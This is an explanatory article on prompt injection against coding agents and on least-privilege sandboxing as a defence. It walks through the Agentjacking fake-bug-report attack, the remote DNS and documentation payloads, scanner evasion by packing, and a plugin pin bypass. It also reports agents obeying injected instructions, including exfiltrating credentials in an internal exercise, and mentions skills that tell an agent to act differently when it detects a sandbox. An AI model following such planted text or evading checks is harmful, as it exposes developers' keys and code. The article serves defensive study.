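# Least-privilege sandboxing for coding agents: limiting what an injected instruction can reach

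## How does a planted instruction take control of a coding agent?

A coding agent is a large language model inside a program that lets it read and edit files and run commands. Claude Code, Cursor and Codex are examples. A developer types a request such as "fix the failing tests", and the agent opens files, changes them, runs the tests and tries again until they pass. It often does this on the developer's machine and under the developer's account. Unless something restricts it, the agent can read, delete or send whatever the developer can.

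Much of what a coding agent reads while working comes from strangers. Prompt injection is text that an attacker plants for the model to follow as an instruction. It is "indirect" when it arrives in material the agent reads rather than in the user's request. One response is least-privilege sandboxing. Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its current task needs, and a sandbox is a boundary, enforced outside the model, on what a process can read, write, run or contact. It is designed on the assumption that injections will sometimes work, and it limits what they can then reach.

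### One turn of the loop

A language model only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, opens the files and runs the commands. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes how the two work in a cycle. The model reads the context, which is the running transcript of the session. It proposes a tool call, which is one action with its details filled in, such as reading a particular file. The harness carries out the action and appends the result to the context. The model then reads the updated context and proposes the next action.

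In one example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix the login code, and the agent runs the tests. One test file, which came from a malicious contributor or a compromised dependency, prints an official-looking notice that a signing key has changed and that a source file needs the new value. The value belongs to the attacker, who can forge login tokens once it is in the code. The harness adds the test output, including the notice, to the model's context. The model then proposes the edit, and the harness makes it. The edit touches no password file and contacts no outside server, so a rule that checks for either would not detect it.

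The model cannot reliably tell the notice from a real one. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) attributes this to the model receiving the user's request, the project's files and the output of commands as one sequence of tokens, or small units of text. Models are useful because they follow instructions in that sequence, but they cannot reliably rank those instructions by source. Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which data typed into a form runs as a database command.

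What a hijacked tool call can do depends on its type. Bouras and colleagues group an agent's actions into reading, writing and executing. Executing is the broadest category, because an unrestricted shell command can reach the network, read secrets, rewrite the project's history or install software.

### Where an attacker can write

Bouras and colleagues trust only the user's request, the developer's own configuration of the agent and the user's private settings. They treat everything from the repository (the project's shared store of files) or from a command's output as untrusted. That leaves an attacker many places to write:

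| Where the text sits | Who can write there | How it enters the context |
|---|---|---|
| README and other documentation | Any contributor to the repository | The agent opens it for background |
| Agent instruction file | Anyone who can change the repository | The harness loads it automatically |
| Skill, an add-on folder of instructions and scripts | The skill's author or a contributor | The harness loads it for a task |
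| Code comments | Contributors and authors of bundled third-party code | The agent reads the file |
| Command output | Whoever controls the test, script or package that runs | The harness appends it |
| Issues, the public to-do list of a project | On a public project, anyone | A connector or web page supplies it |
| Error reports | Often anyone with a public key | A connector supplies it |

In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) analyzed eight widely used coding agents and found at least one route for indirect injection in each. All eight kept their instruction files inside the workspace, the project folder the agent may change, and seven passed those files to the model without notifying the user. A directory listing could also carry an injection, because file names are text. By combining such weaknesses, the researchers ran commands of their choice on five of the agents and, on four,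 extracted data from anywhere on the machine, all without a click or approval from the user. They withheld the products' names while the vendors worked on repairs, so the counts describe the defaults of 2025 and can't be used to rank today's products.

The harmful text need not be in the repository at all, since code that looks clean can fetch it while running.

### Agentjacking

An attack demonstrated in June 2026 is an example of the last row of the table. Sentry collects crash reports from running software. Each customer's website carries a key that only permits sending reports, and because the key is visible in the page's code, anyone can use it to send a report. Coding agents read the reports through a connector built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for attaching outside tools to agents. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) attributes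 the flaw to the combination of Sentry accepting arbitrary text from strangers and the connector passing that text to the agent as trusted system output.

The researchers planted reports containing an instruction for the agent to run a software package. They put the instruction in a false "resolution" section formatted like Sentry's own guidance. Hackread's *Agentjacking* explains that the package was the researchers' own and only confirmed that it had run. A developer triggered the attack by making an ordinary request for the agent to deal with outstanding errors.

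The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that the attack worked 85 per cent of the time in controlled tests against Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Telling the agents to ignore untrusted data did not stop the attack. Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with usable keys exposed. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, adds that the team confirmed the flaw against more than 100 real targets. Tenet sells security for AI agents, however, and neither Muncaster nor The Next Web gives the number of trials behind the 85 per cent. The results are good evidence that the attack usually worked on mid-2026 products, but weak evidence for any exact rate.

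Sentry added a filter for the specific text in the demonstration but declined to change the underlying design, calling the problem "technically not defensible", according to The Next Web. The filter will not catch a reworded report. Sentry's position is understandable, though, because a crash reporter has to accept text from software it does not control, and that text becomes dangerous only when an agent with broad permissions acts on it. Agents that read support tickets or documentation are exposed in the same way.

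CPO Magazine reports that sandboxing did not prevent agents from reading the planted instructions and acting on them. If an agent's job includes reading error reports, no sandbox can stop it from reading instructions planted there. Whether its actions do harm depends on what the sandbox permits, and a sandbox that lets the agent download packages and see the developer's keys permits most of what an attacker would want to do.

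### The confused deputy

Tenet's researchers stress that every action in their chain was authorised. The developer may run packages and the agent acts for the developer, so the usual security tools flagged nothing. This pattern is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a "nearly true" story about a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, at the timesharing company Tymshare. The staff gave the compiler permission to write files in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

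Hardy could find no sensible check to add to the compiler. Refusing files in other directories would break legitimate uses, and a list of sensitive files would need updating whenever someone created a new one. Hardy thought the problem was that the compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the staff who installed it, with no way to specify which authority it was using. His remedy was the capability, a specific permission that both identifies a file and allows a program to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing records would have no capability for them to give.

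The compiler had what security researchers call ambient authority, which is permission that a program has simply because of whose account it runs under, and that it can use by naming a resource. Bouras and colleagues find the same kind of authority in coding agents, where the harness holds the user's privileges and the model names the resources to use them on. The agent's position is arguably worse, because outside text can supply its whole plan, including the choice of action and the reason for it, while the compiler took only one file name from an outsider.

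Least privilege limits the authority available for misuse. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. Two more of their eight design principles matter for sandboxes. The first is to deny access by default and list what is permitted. If that list omits something legitimate, somebody complains, while a gap in a list of prohibitions can go unnoticed for years. The second is to check every access to every object.

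Least privilege would have only partly solved the problem at Tymshare. If the compiler had been able to write only to the statistics file, the billing records would have survived, but a user could still have named the statistics file as the output file and ruined it. Hardy notes that this file needs protection too. Coding agents have the same problem. An agent assigned to edit the login code needs permission to change it, and an injected instruction can use that permission to add the forged key there.

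### What theft requires

According to Willison, an attacker can steal data through an injected instruction only if the agent reads untrusted content, has access to private data, and can communicate with the outside world. The attacker plants the instruction in the untrusted content, and the agent uses its outside access to send the private data out. His example is a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub that met all three conditions. It could read both private repositories and public issues, which an attacker can file, and it could open pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that exposed the private data.

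An unrestricted coding agent on a developer's laptop meets all three conditions in ordinary use. It reads other people's code, the disk holds private source code and access keys, and the shell has an internet connection. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of the many cases Willison has collected, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. That is often the practical choice, because an agent that reads no outside text and sees no private code is of little use to most developers. It is also difficult, because any web request can carry data out, including one that loads an image, and so can a link that the user clicks.

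The three conditions apply only to theft. In the signing-key example, the attacker needs an agent that reads the notice and can write to the file, but does not need private data from the machine or an outgoing connection during the attack. The same is true of an attack that deletes a project. Closing the network therefore does not prevent sabotage, which requires separate limits on the agent's write access.

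### Why resistance in the model is not a boundary

Developers train models to disregard planted instructions, and this works fairly well. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports results for Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model, on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Attacks succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time on a single attempt. After 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts to what has failed, the success rate was 5 to 6 per cent.

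Simple arithmetic shows how a small rate grows. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.5 per cent over 100 attempts and 63 per cent over 1,000. It reaches 50 per cent at about 693 attempts.

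The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which can be checked against measurements. For Opus 4.7 it gives 9.5 per cent where Anthropic measured 5 to 6, but rounding could account for the gap, since a true single-attempt rate of 0.055 per cent would yield about 5.4. The figures for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 are clearer evidence against independence. VentureBeat reports that attacks on that model, when it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time on one attempt and 78.6 per cent by the 200th. If attempts were independent, the rate would have passed 78.6 per cent by the eighth and neared 100 per cent long before the 200th. The likely explanation is that attacks succeeded quickly in some scenarios and failed every time in others. The formula therefore correctly predicts that the success rate rises with repeated attempts, but it can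 badly overstate how fast.

Correlation can also help the attacker. If someone sent one planted report to each of the 2,388 organisations Tenet found, with a success rate of 0.1 per cent, the formula would give a 91 per cent chance of at least one success. But the reports would be copies of the same text going to a handful of models, so they would tend to succeed or fail together. Wording that works against one developer's agent would therefore probably work against many.

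According to the same VentureBeat report, none of 200 attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in a constrained coding environment. That is a strong result, but if the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Later models have improved on some measures. Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. Digital Applied (2026), summarising the safety report for that model and its sibling Claude Fable 5, puts the success rate of adaptive attacks in coding at 0.41 per cent, against 2.09 per cent for the earlier Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. Newer models have since been released. These percentages come from different tests and do not form a single trend.

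A low benchmark rate is also weak evidence of how an agent will handle an attack that arrives by another route. In February 2026, during an internal exercise, an Anthropic researcher persuaded a colleague by email to paste a prompt into Claude Code. Among routine setup tasks, the prompt asked Claude to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. This was direct rather than indirect injection. The model's defences rely on what the user appears to want, so they had little basis for resisting instructions the user had supplied.

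Saltzer and Schroeder did not count a mechanism as protection if it made accidental mistakes rare but could be bypassed deliberately, because a systematic attack is not an accident. A model's trained resistance to injected instructions is better than the mechanisms they had in mind, since bypassing it takes skill and repeated effort. But training only makes the model less likely to obey, and the attacker chooses the text it must resist. A sandbox can have bugs too, but one that correctly blocks network connections will block them however persuasive the injected instruction is.

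### The chance of success and the damage

Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood. The potential damage, or blast radius, is everything an attacker in full control of the agent could steal or destroy, and it grows as people give agents more access. Expected loss is roughly the chance of a successful injection multiplied by the damage it does. If a model becomes ten times harder to fool but its owner also gives it access to ten times as much of value, the expected loss stays the same.

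Training and prompts that ask the user to approve an action affect an attack's chance of success, while limits on files, credentials and network traffic mainly affect the damage. In the Agentjacking tests, a hijacked agent could reach cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private repositories. If the same agents had run without access to any of these, the 85 per cent success rate could have stayed the same, but a real attacker would have gained far less. Anthropic notes that credentials that never enter the sandbox can't be extracted from it, whether through an attack, a user's carelessness or the model taking an unexpected path.

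## Why does scanning code beforehand miss a payload fetched at runtime?

Limiting an agent's access assumes that some harmful text will reach it. Many developers would rather stop that text earlier, by checking a repository or skill before the agent opens it. The usual method is static scanning, which means inspecting files without running them. Some scanners match patterns typical of malware, some use a language model to judge the files, and some do both. If scanners were reliable, an agent could safely have broad permissions over anything that passed.

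Scanning code beforehand misses a payload fetched at runtime because the payload isn't in the files being scanned. An attacker can publish a package that contains no payload and downloads one while it runs. Better scanners can catch more of the harmful material hidden inside packages, but no improvement in how they read the files will find a payload that is downloaded later.

### The 0DIN repository

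0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding and reporting flaws in AI systems, published an example in June 2026. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) asked whether an attacker who controls only a public repository, and puts no malicious line in it, could run code on the machine of anyone who opens the repository with Claude Code.

The researchers built what looked like a small tool for deploying software. Its setup notes said to install the dependencies and then initialise the tool. Anyone who tried to use it before initialising it got an error message naming the initialisation command, as happens with plenty of legitimate software. The initialisation script looked up a DNS record and ran the text it received as a command. DNS translates domain names into network addresses, but a domain's owner can also store free text there. The researchers had stored a command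 that opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine that gives someone elsewhere a command line on it.

The developer in the demonstration asked Claude Code only to get the project running. Claude Code installed the dependencies, hit the error and ran the command the error message recommended. The terminal showed two lines, one about initialising and one saying the environment was ready. By then the attacker had a command line under the developer's account and could read every key and token in the session's environment. The attacker could also have installed something to keep that access after the connection closed.

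Hall and Engelbrecht explain why three possible defences would each find nothing alarming:

| Defence | What it had to judge | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Static scanner | A setup script containing a DNS lookup | The text stored in the record |
| Network monitor | A name lookup, which computers make constantly | The reason for the lookup and the use of the answer |
| Coding agent | A documented fix for a routine error | The contents of the record, which the script ran directly |

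The command in the DNS record was encoded, so a monitor looking for the text of a known attack would have missed it too. An attacker could also replace the payload at any time without changing the repository, so reviewers would have no diff to check.

Hall and Engelbrecht overstate their case when they say that no scanner would ever catch this. The repository didn't contain the command, but it did contain the line that ran the downloaded text, and a careful reviewer could have asked why a setup script executes a configuration value. A network monitor might also have noticed the reverse shell, an outgoing connection to an unfamiliar server, though only after the command had run. Their single demonstration shows that the attack can work, but they give no success rate. The attack doesn't depend much on a weakness specific to language models, since a person following the same setup notes would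 have run the same script. An agent makes it easier by carrying out all the steps without pausing long enough for someone to check them.

### AIR's skill

The security firm AIR ran a larger experiment with a skill that did not even contain a line that ran downloaded text. The skill offered to build a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. According to the security news site The Hacker News, AIR submitted it to a GitHub collection that about 36,000 users had starred, and the maintainers accepted it after a few days. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those built into the skill directory skills.sh, all marked it safe.

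The skill told the agent to install Stitch's software by following the documentation at an external address that AIR controlled. During the scans, the address led to the genuine Stitch documentation. After many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, but a real attacker's script could have done anything the agent's permissions allowed.

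AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Nobody else has confirmed that number, and AIR's report promoted the managed skill marketplace it sells. The method is easier to check. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, examined the file, which was still on GitHub in September, and found no malicious line. Its setup section told the agent to trust the linked documentation, install anything missing and spare the user the technical details. Hoppe points out that an honest author would write much the same for a new tool that changes often. The only thing wrong was the documentation link's address, which contained the product's name, so a reader would have to know Google's real address to notice.

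Criminals also use remote payloads. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the ClawHavoc campaign, which put more than 300 malicious skills on one marketplace. The skills' instructions told the agent to fetch and run a program as an installation requirement, and the program stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

A link can also become harmful even if the person who wrote it meant no harm. Documentation writers often use made-up web addresses as examples, and someone can later register or take over those addresses. *Placeholder third-party[.]com Referenced Across 1,700+ Repositories Now Serves Malicious Content* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that one such address is now used to try to trick Windows users into running a command. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a similar finding by Manifold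 Security, which traced such addresses to 349 agent skills and about 359,000 files on GitHub. A scan of those files when they were new would have found nothing wrong because the addresses were not yet harmful.

### What a scan can and cannot establish

Let F be the files in a package, D the data that arrives from outside during a run, and E the machine and account used for the run. What happens during the run depends on all three, so we can write it as B(F, D, E). A static scanner's verdict depends only on the files, so we can write it as V(F).

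In AIR's experiment, only the page that the skill fetched changed between runs. The skill behaved harmlessly with the genuine Stitch documentation and harmfully with the page that replaced it. A scanner that checks only the skill's files gives the same verdict for both runs. Calling the skill safe is wrong for the second run, and calling it malicious is wrong for the first. A more capable scanner would have the same problem, because the difference between the runs isn't in the files.

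A scanner could follow the skill's links and inspect the linked pages, but it would then be judging F together with D₁, which in AIR's case was Google's real documentation. Repeating the scan every day would shorten the time a changed page goes unnoticed, though the agent might still read the page before the next scan. The Hacker News notes that Anthropic's own documentation warns about skills that fetch external addresses for this reason.

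An ordinary weather program downloads a forecast and displays it. Unless the program has a bug, the forecast can't make it run a command, because the programmer has fixed what outside data can do. A coding agent has no such limit, because any page the model reads may change what the agent does next. A scanner that looks only for code that executes downloads will therefore miss a skill like AIR's, which needed only a link to documentation.

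A scanner can still correctly report that a package might run or follow material supplied later by someone else, since that is a fact about F. It is harder to decide what to do with the report.

### Could scanners flag every download?

A scanner could reject any package that downloads something and runs it, or that tells an agent to follow instructions on an outside page. This rule would catch the 0DIN repository and, if it covered documentation links, AIR's skill, but it would also reject a lot of legitimate software. Installers routinely download programs and run them. Package managers, which fetch the libraries a project depends on, do the same and sometimes run code during installation.

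Suppose that 1 per cent of the packages that fit the rule are malicious. The rule would catch all of them, but 99 of every 100 alarms would be false. Someone then has to examine each flagged package and, like the scan, can miss an attack because the remote material may be harmless when they check it. People also tend to start dismissing alarms when most of them are false.

Honest skills can also look alarming. In *The sorry state of skill distribution*, the security consultancy Trail of Bits describes a script in Anthropic's official skills for handling Office documents. Some sandboxes block a kind of connection that the office program LibreOffice needs, and the script gets round this by loading a compiled library into LibreOffice. Trail of Bits found it hard to imagine a skill doing anything more suspicious, but Cisco's scanner rated it a low or medium concern, apparently because the script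 included an explanation. An attacker can write an explanation too, so a scanner that accepts explanations will pass some malicious skills. Ignoring explanations would make it reject some honest ones.

A public marketplace with tens of thousands of skills would reject much of its stock if it banned skills that depend on an outside page. A company that needs 20 skills could reasonably apply the same ban, and either rewrite the useful skills it refuses or do without them.

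### Payloads hidden inside the package

Scanners also miss harmful material that is in the package all along, because they fail to read or understand it. This problem has different remedies, and statistics about it shouldn't be used to measure the remote-payload problem.

In June 2026, Trail of Bits reported getting malicious skills past the scanning on ClawHub (a large skill marketplace), Cisco's scanner and all three scanners built into skills.sh. Three of its four test skills took less than an hour in total to devise and build. ClawHub's own scanner never reached the harmful part because it cut long files short. Other scanners did not examine compiled code or the contents of document files. The fourth skill took a few hours. It redirected the agent's package downloads to a server that an attacker could control, and described this as a company's standard configuration. The scanning model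 accepted the description, although nothing in the skill could confirm it.

Trail of Bits sent Cisco a change that makes the scanner refuse file types it can't inspect. This fixes one flaw but doesn't address the persuasive description, which is ordinary text in a permitted file. Like real attackers, the researchers could also run the scanner themselves and revise the skill until it passed. Repeated attempts help an attacker even more here than against a model's trained resistance, because the attacker can make them all in private before publishing the skill.

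Ji and colleagues measured this weakness on a larger scale. They collected 1,613 real malicious skills and wrote a program, SkillCloak, that disguises a skill without changing what it does. One of its two methods rewrites the details that a scanner's rules look for. The other, called packing, moves the harmful material into folders or file types that the scanner skips, as every scanner skips some to save money and avoid false alarms. The skill then restores the material when the agent runs the skill.

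For each of the eight scanners, more than 90 per cent of the malicious skills it had caught before packing got past it afterwards. The researchers tested the two scanners that rely on language models, which cost more to run, on a random sample of 100 skills. In separate tests with Codex and Claude Code, ordinary skills worked about as well after packing as before, so an attacker loses little by packing a skill.

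The study's threat model requires a malicious skill to be self-contained, so all of its behaviour comes from the package's contents. The 90 per cent figure is therefore strong evidence that scanners miss malicious content in the packages they scan, but it isn't direct evidence about payloads supplied later.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious SkillBench*, tested the opposite error as well, which is calling a harmless skill malicious. They combined 13 public collections into a set of 9,740 skills, 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless. They trained simple classifiers on the words in the skills' instructions and compared the best of these with three existing scanners. The hardest test used skills from collections that the classifiers had not trained on:

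| Detector | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trained word classifier | 95.6% | 62.4% |
| SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| Cisco, local configuration | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| SkillSpector, without its language model | 0% | 0.6% |

None of them caught most of the malicious skills while leaving most of the harmless ones alone. In a marketplace of 10,000 skills, 100 of them malicious, the classifier would catch about 96 malicious skills but also flag about 6,180 harmless ones, so only about 1.5 per cent of its alarms would be correct. It flagged only about 9 per cent of harmless skills from familiar collections, so much of what it had learned was apparently the style of particular collections.

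Wang and colleagues gave the detectors only the main instruction text of each skill, without its scripts, and ran the commercial tools in restricted settings. Cisco's scanner caught 2.5 per cent of malicious skills in that test but 98.6 per cent of the undisguised real-world skills in one of Ji and colleagues' tests. Differences in the samples and settings probably explain most of that gap, so a detection rate is of little use in judging a scanner without details of the test. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* also cites research in which seven scanners agreed on fewer than one in 500 of their combined flags.

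### Curated sources

Trail of Bits concludes that organisations should stop relying on scanners to decide what to trust. It recommends a curated collection, in which named people decide which skills to include and who may change them. It maintains such a collection itself, and Anthropic lets organisations manage the plugins available to their staff. Hoppe goes further and recommends that people write their own skills.

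Curation helps mostly because it relies on judging authors rather than text. A known author with a reputation to lose is less likely to swap a page after review, and someone is responsible for noticing a swap. A curator can also enforce rules too strict for a public marketplace, such as a ban on external instructions.

The maintainers of a popular collection reviewed and accepted AIR's skill as an ordinary submission. The collection's stars were for the collection as a whole, not for the new skill. A curator who reads a skill once has the same information as a scanner, and will also approve a link that is harmless at the time but can change later. Curation protects against remote payloads only if the curator also controls the remote material, for example by copying the documentation into the package.

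### Pinning, and the flaw in it

Even a well-chosen package can change after review. Red Hat (2026) warns that plugins for Claude Code install without a fixed version or a check on their contents, so a user who reinstalls one gets whatever its repository holds at that moment. One malicious change can then reach everyone who installs afterwards. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports findings by Zenity Labs that attackers copied existing skills and later added code to steal credentials.

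Pinning is the standard remedy. The marketplace records a commit hash, a string of 40 characters calculated from one snapshot of the code, and the agent installs only that snapshot. Any change to the code produces a different hash. If the agent enforces the pin, the author can't replace the reviewed version with another.

In September 2026, the company AIR showed in *Plugin4Shell* that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested a plugin's pinned snapshot but never checked that they had received it. Git, the program that fetches the code, can interpret some names in more than one way. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could exploit this to deliver different code while the agent reported a normal installation. The user did not have to click or approve anything.

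The fix is a short check that the agent runs after fetching the code. It identifies which snapshot it has and stops unless that matches the pin. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, reported on 21 September that Anthropic had fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had not yet released a fix for Copilot, and Google did not intend to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. Marketplaces could not fully solve the problem themselves because the check has to happen inside the agent.

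AIR also has a commercial interest, and its announcement says that customers of its marketplace were not affected. But AIR's word isn't the only evidence of the flaw, because two vendors changed their products in response. The agents broke Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of checking every access when they requested the right code and assumed they had received it.

Pinning has a more basic limit, because even a correct implementation fixes only F and leaves D free to change. AIR could change what its skill did without altering the skill, so a pinned copy would still have sent the agent to the new page. The 0DIN payload could also change while the repository stayed the same.

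Pinning the downloads as well would extend the protection to them. A script can carry the expected hash of each file it fetches and refuse to run any file that doesn't match. A reviewer can then inspect the exact file that will run. In the notation above, this effectively moves D into F. Pinning works well for a particular version of a library, but badly for a documentation page that changes every week or a service that has to return fresh data. A skill that updates itself would stop working.

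Hall and Engelbrecht propose that agents show the user what a setup command will run, including anything its scripts fetch. This would help only if the agent saved the fetched material and ran that same copy. If it fetched the material again to run it, the server could send something different.

### Trial runs

Ji and colleagues address this with SkillDetonate, a system that gives a skill to an agent in a sandbox and records the requests that the resulting programs make to the operating system. These requests can reveal a theft however well it is disguised, because the skill still has to read private data and send it somewhere.

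When the skill reads a sensitive file, such as one holding access keys, SkillDetonate supplies a unique marker instead of the real contents. It then follows the marker through files, programs and the agent's context, and reports a theft if data derived from the marker goes to a destination outside an allowlist. It also reports writes outside permitted folders and programs that the skill installs or runs from untrusted sources. If the skill creates new instruction files while running, SkillDetonate also gives those to the agent so that packed instructions can take effect.

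On a benchmark built from 150 malicious skills and disguised versions of them, SkillDetonate detected 97 per cent, with false alarms on 2 per cent of harmless skills. It also detected 87 per cent of 622 real-world malicious skills. Disguises made little difference to SkillDetonate, but rewriting the real-world skills cut the detection rate of Cisco's scanner from 98.6 to 10.1 per cent. Removing the step that feeds new instructions to the agent cut SkillDetonate's detection of packed skills from 95 to 30 per cent. Removing the markers raised false alarms from 2 to 16 per cent, because many harmless skills also open sensitive files or use the network.

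SkillDetonate is a large improvement on static scanning. In the imagined marketplace with 100 malicious skills among 10,000, it would catch about 97 and raise about 198 false alarms, so roughly a third of its alarms would be correct. A trial took about two and a half minutes on average, compared with 21 seconds for Cisco's scanner, which is acceptable for a check run once per skill.

The 87 per cent figure probably overstates SkillDetonate's detection rate somewhat. The researchers began with 703 real-world skills and kept those whose harmful behaviour they could reproduce in a single Linux sandbox. If SkillDetonate had missed all 81 excluded skills, its detection rate would have been about 77 per cent. The selection also required self-contained behaviour, so the result provides little evidence about skills whose owner controls a remote server.

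In most of the misses, the agent read the harmful instruction but did not follow it, so there was no harmful behaviour to record. A different model, or the same one on another day, might follow it. In other cases, the skill depended on a server that was no longer running or an account that the researchers had not set up, so it did nothing.

An attacker can deliberately produce the same result as a dead server, because whoever runs the server chooses the reply to each request. The server can send genuine documentation until the skill has become popular, as AIR's did. It can also vary its replies by the visitor's network address, the visitor's operating system or the time of day. Ahmed describes the redirects from the placeholder addresses as cloaked, meaning that some visitors get a harmless page. SkillDetonate runs on Linux, so a page that attacks only Windows users would appear harmless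 in its trials.

Repeated trial runs can still miss an attack. If a server attacked one visitor in 1,000 at random, it would get through 100 trial runs undetected about 90 per cent of the time. A server that detected the trial environment could avoid discovery in every run. Ji and colleagues note that a malicious skill can also contain instructions for the agent to consider whether it is in a sandbox and to behave differently if so. They compare this with a long-established result that perfect malware detection is impossible, and they aim to reduce the problem rather than solve it.

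A trial run therefore observes B(F, D, E) for one set of outside data and one environment. That is much better than observing F alone, but the later run on the developer's machine will use whatever the server sends then. SkillDetonate could flag every program the skill downloads and runs, but that would bring back the false alarms from legitimate installers. Keeping the restrictions in place during real use is more dependable. For instance, if the sandbox refuses the connection, the skill can't download anything from the server.

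### What scanning is still good for

Ji and colleagues recommend keeping static scanners as "hygiene" but not using them as the basis for trust. That seems right, because many attackers reuse known malware without disguising it, and the 98.6 per cent result for Cisco's scanner suggests that scanning can catch a large share of skills that contain known malware with little effort. A scan can also find a password left in a file by mistake.

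Scanners are more useful when they report facts they can verify from the files alone. They can reject packages containing files they can't read, though this also blocks some legitimate images and compiled programs. They can also record a hash of everything they inspected, so the harness can confirm before each run that the files haven't changed. Ji and colleagues point out that this check would expose a packed skill when it restores its hidden files, though it would not help with harmful text that had already passed the scan.

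A scanner can also list the outside addresses it finds in a package and the places where the code runs something it has downloaded. The list may be incomplete, because a program can assemble an address while it runs. But a reviewer can use it to ask specific questions, such as why a skill for a Google product links to a site that Google doesn't own. Whoever configures the sandbox can also use it as a first draft of the connections the package needs, and block the rest.

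## What enforces the boundary around an agent, and how strong is it?

Something outside the model has to enforce the boundary. On a developer's machine this is usually the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the disk, the network and every running program. Some products go further and run the agent's commands in a container or a virtual machine. The options differ mainly in how much of the host the agent's code can still reach.

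### How the kernel refuses an action

To open a file or a network connection, a program has to make a system call, which is a request for the kernel to do one specific thing. The kernel checks whether that process is allowed to do it, then either does it or returns an error. It makes this decision without access to the prompt or the model's reasoning. Suppose an injected instruction makes an agent run a script that tries to read the developer's SSH keys, which give access to other machines. If the sandbox denies access to the folder that holds them, the script gets an error.

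Checks inside the harness are weaker than kernel enforcement because they examine a command before it starts. Scott Logic, a software consultancy, points out that an agent needs to run code it has written, and that such code can do things the harness would have blocked if the agent had tried them directly. To prevent this, the harness would have to determine in advance everything a script will do, while the kernel only has to check each request when the script makes it.

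The limits also have to cover whatever the first program starts. A test runner may start a shell, which may then start Python. The operating system applies the restrictions to a process and to every process it starts in turn. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, this is why git, package managers and test runners stay within the limits when Codex launches them.

In 0DIN's demonstration, a setup script fetched its payload through a DNS lookup. The script would probably have failed in Claude Code's sandbox, because it would have inherited the shell's restrictions, and Anthropic says UDP traffic, which carries most DNS lookups, can't leave the sandbox. But Claude might then have offered to rerun the script outside the sandbox, where the attack would have worked.

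Programs that were already running don't inherit the sandbox's restrictions. If a service on the host accepts requests from a sandboxed process, the service carries them out with its own permissions.

### From process sandboxes to virtual machines

On macOS, coding agents mostly rely on Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandboxing engine. The harness writes a profile of permitted and forbidden operations and starts a command under it. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 1* (Lisichkin, 2026) explains that a profile can only remove permissions the process would otherwise have had. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland) reports that Apple deprecated the command-line tool for applying profiles in 2016, but that Chrome still depends on it. A command under Seatbelt shares the host's kernel, files and system services. An omission in the profile can expose anything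 the user can reach, and a kernel bug could expose the whole machine.

Linux has no single equivalent, so vendors combine several features:

- Namespaces give a process its own view of part of the system. A process in a network namespace with no connections has no network to use, and one in a separate file namespace sees only the folders someone has placed there.
- Bubblewrap is a small program that sets up namespaces without administrator rights.
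- Landlock is a kernel feature that restricts which files a process can use.
- Seccomp filters system calls by type, so a sandbox can refuse risky kinds altogether.

Claude Code uses bubblewrap, and Codex combines it with seccomp. OpenAI's *Permissions* explains that Codex can fall back on Landlock where the system doesn't support the usual method. Cursor's engineers built directly on Landlock and seccomp because existing tools couldn't hide the files a user had told Cursor to ignore. Seccomp alone wasn't enough because it can't easily determine which file a system call refers to. All these sandboxes share the host's kernel, but seccomp helps by blocking access to some of the kernel's code and any bugs in it.

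Containers use the same kernel features but start from a separate set of files, with their own copies of the tools. The agent sees a host folder only if someone mounts it (makes it available inside the container). This makes mistakes less dangerous, because a folder that nobody thought about isn't exposed. A container still shares the host's kernel, as Docker notes, so a flaw in the kernel or in the software that runs the container can expose the host.

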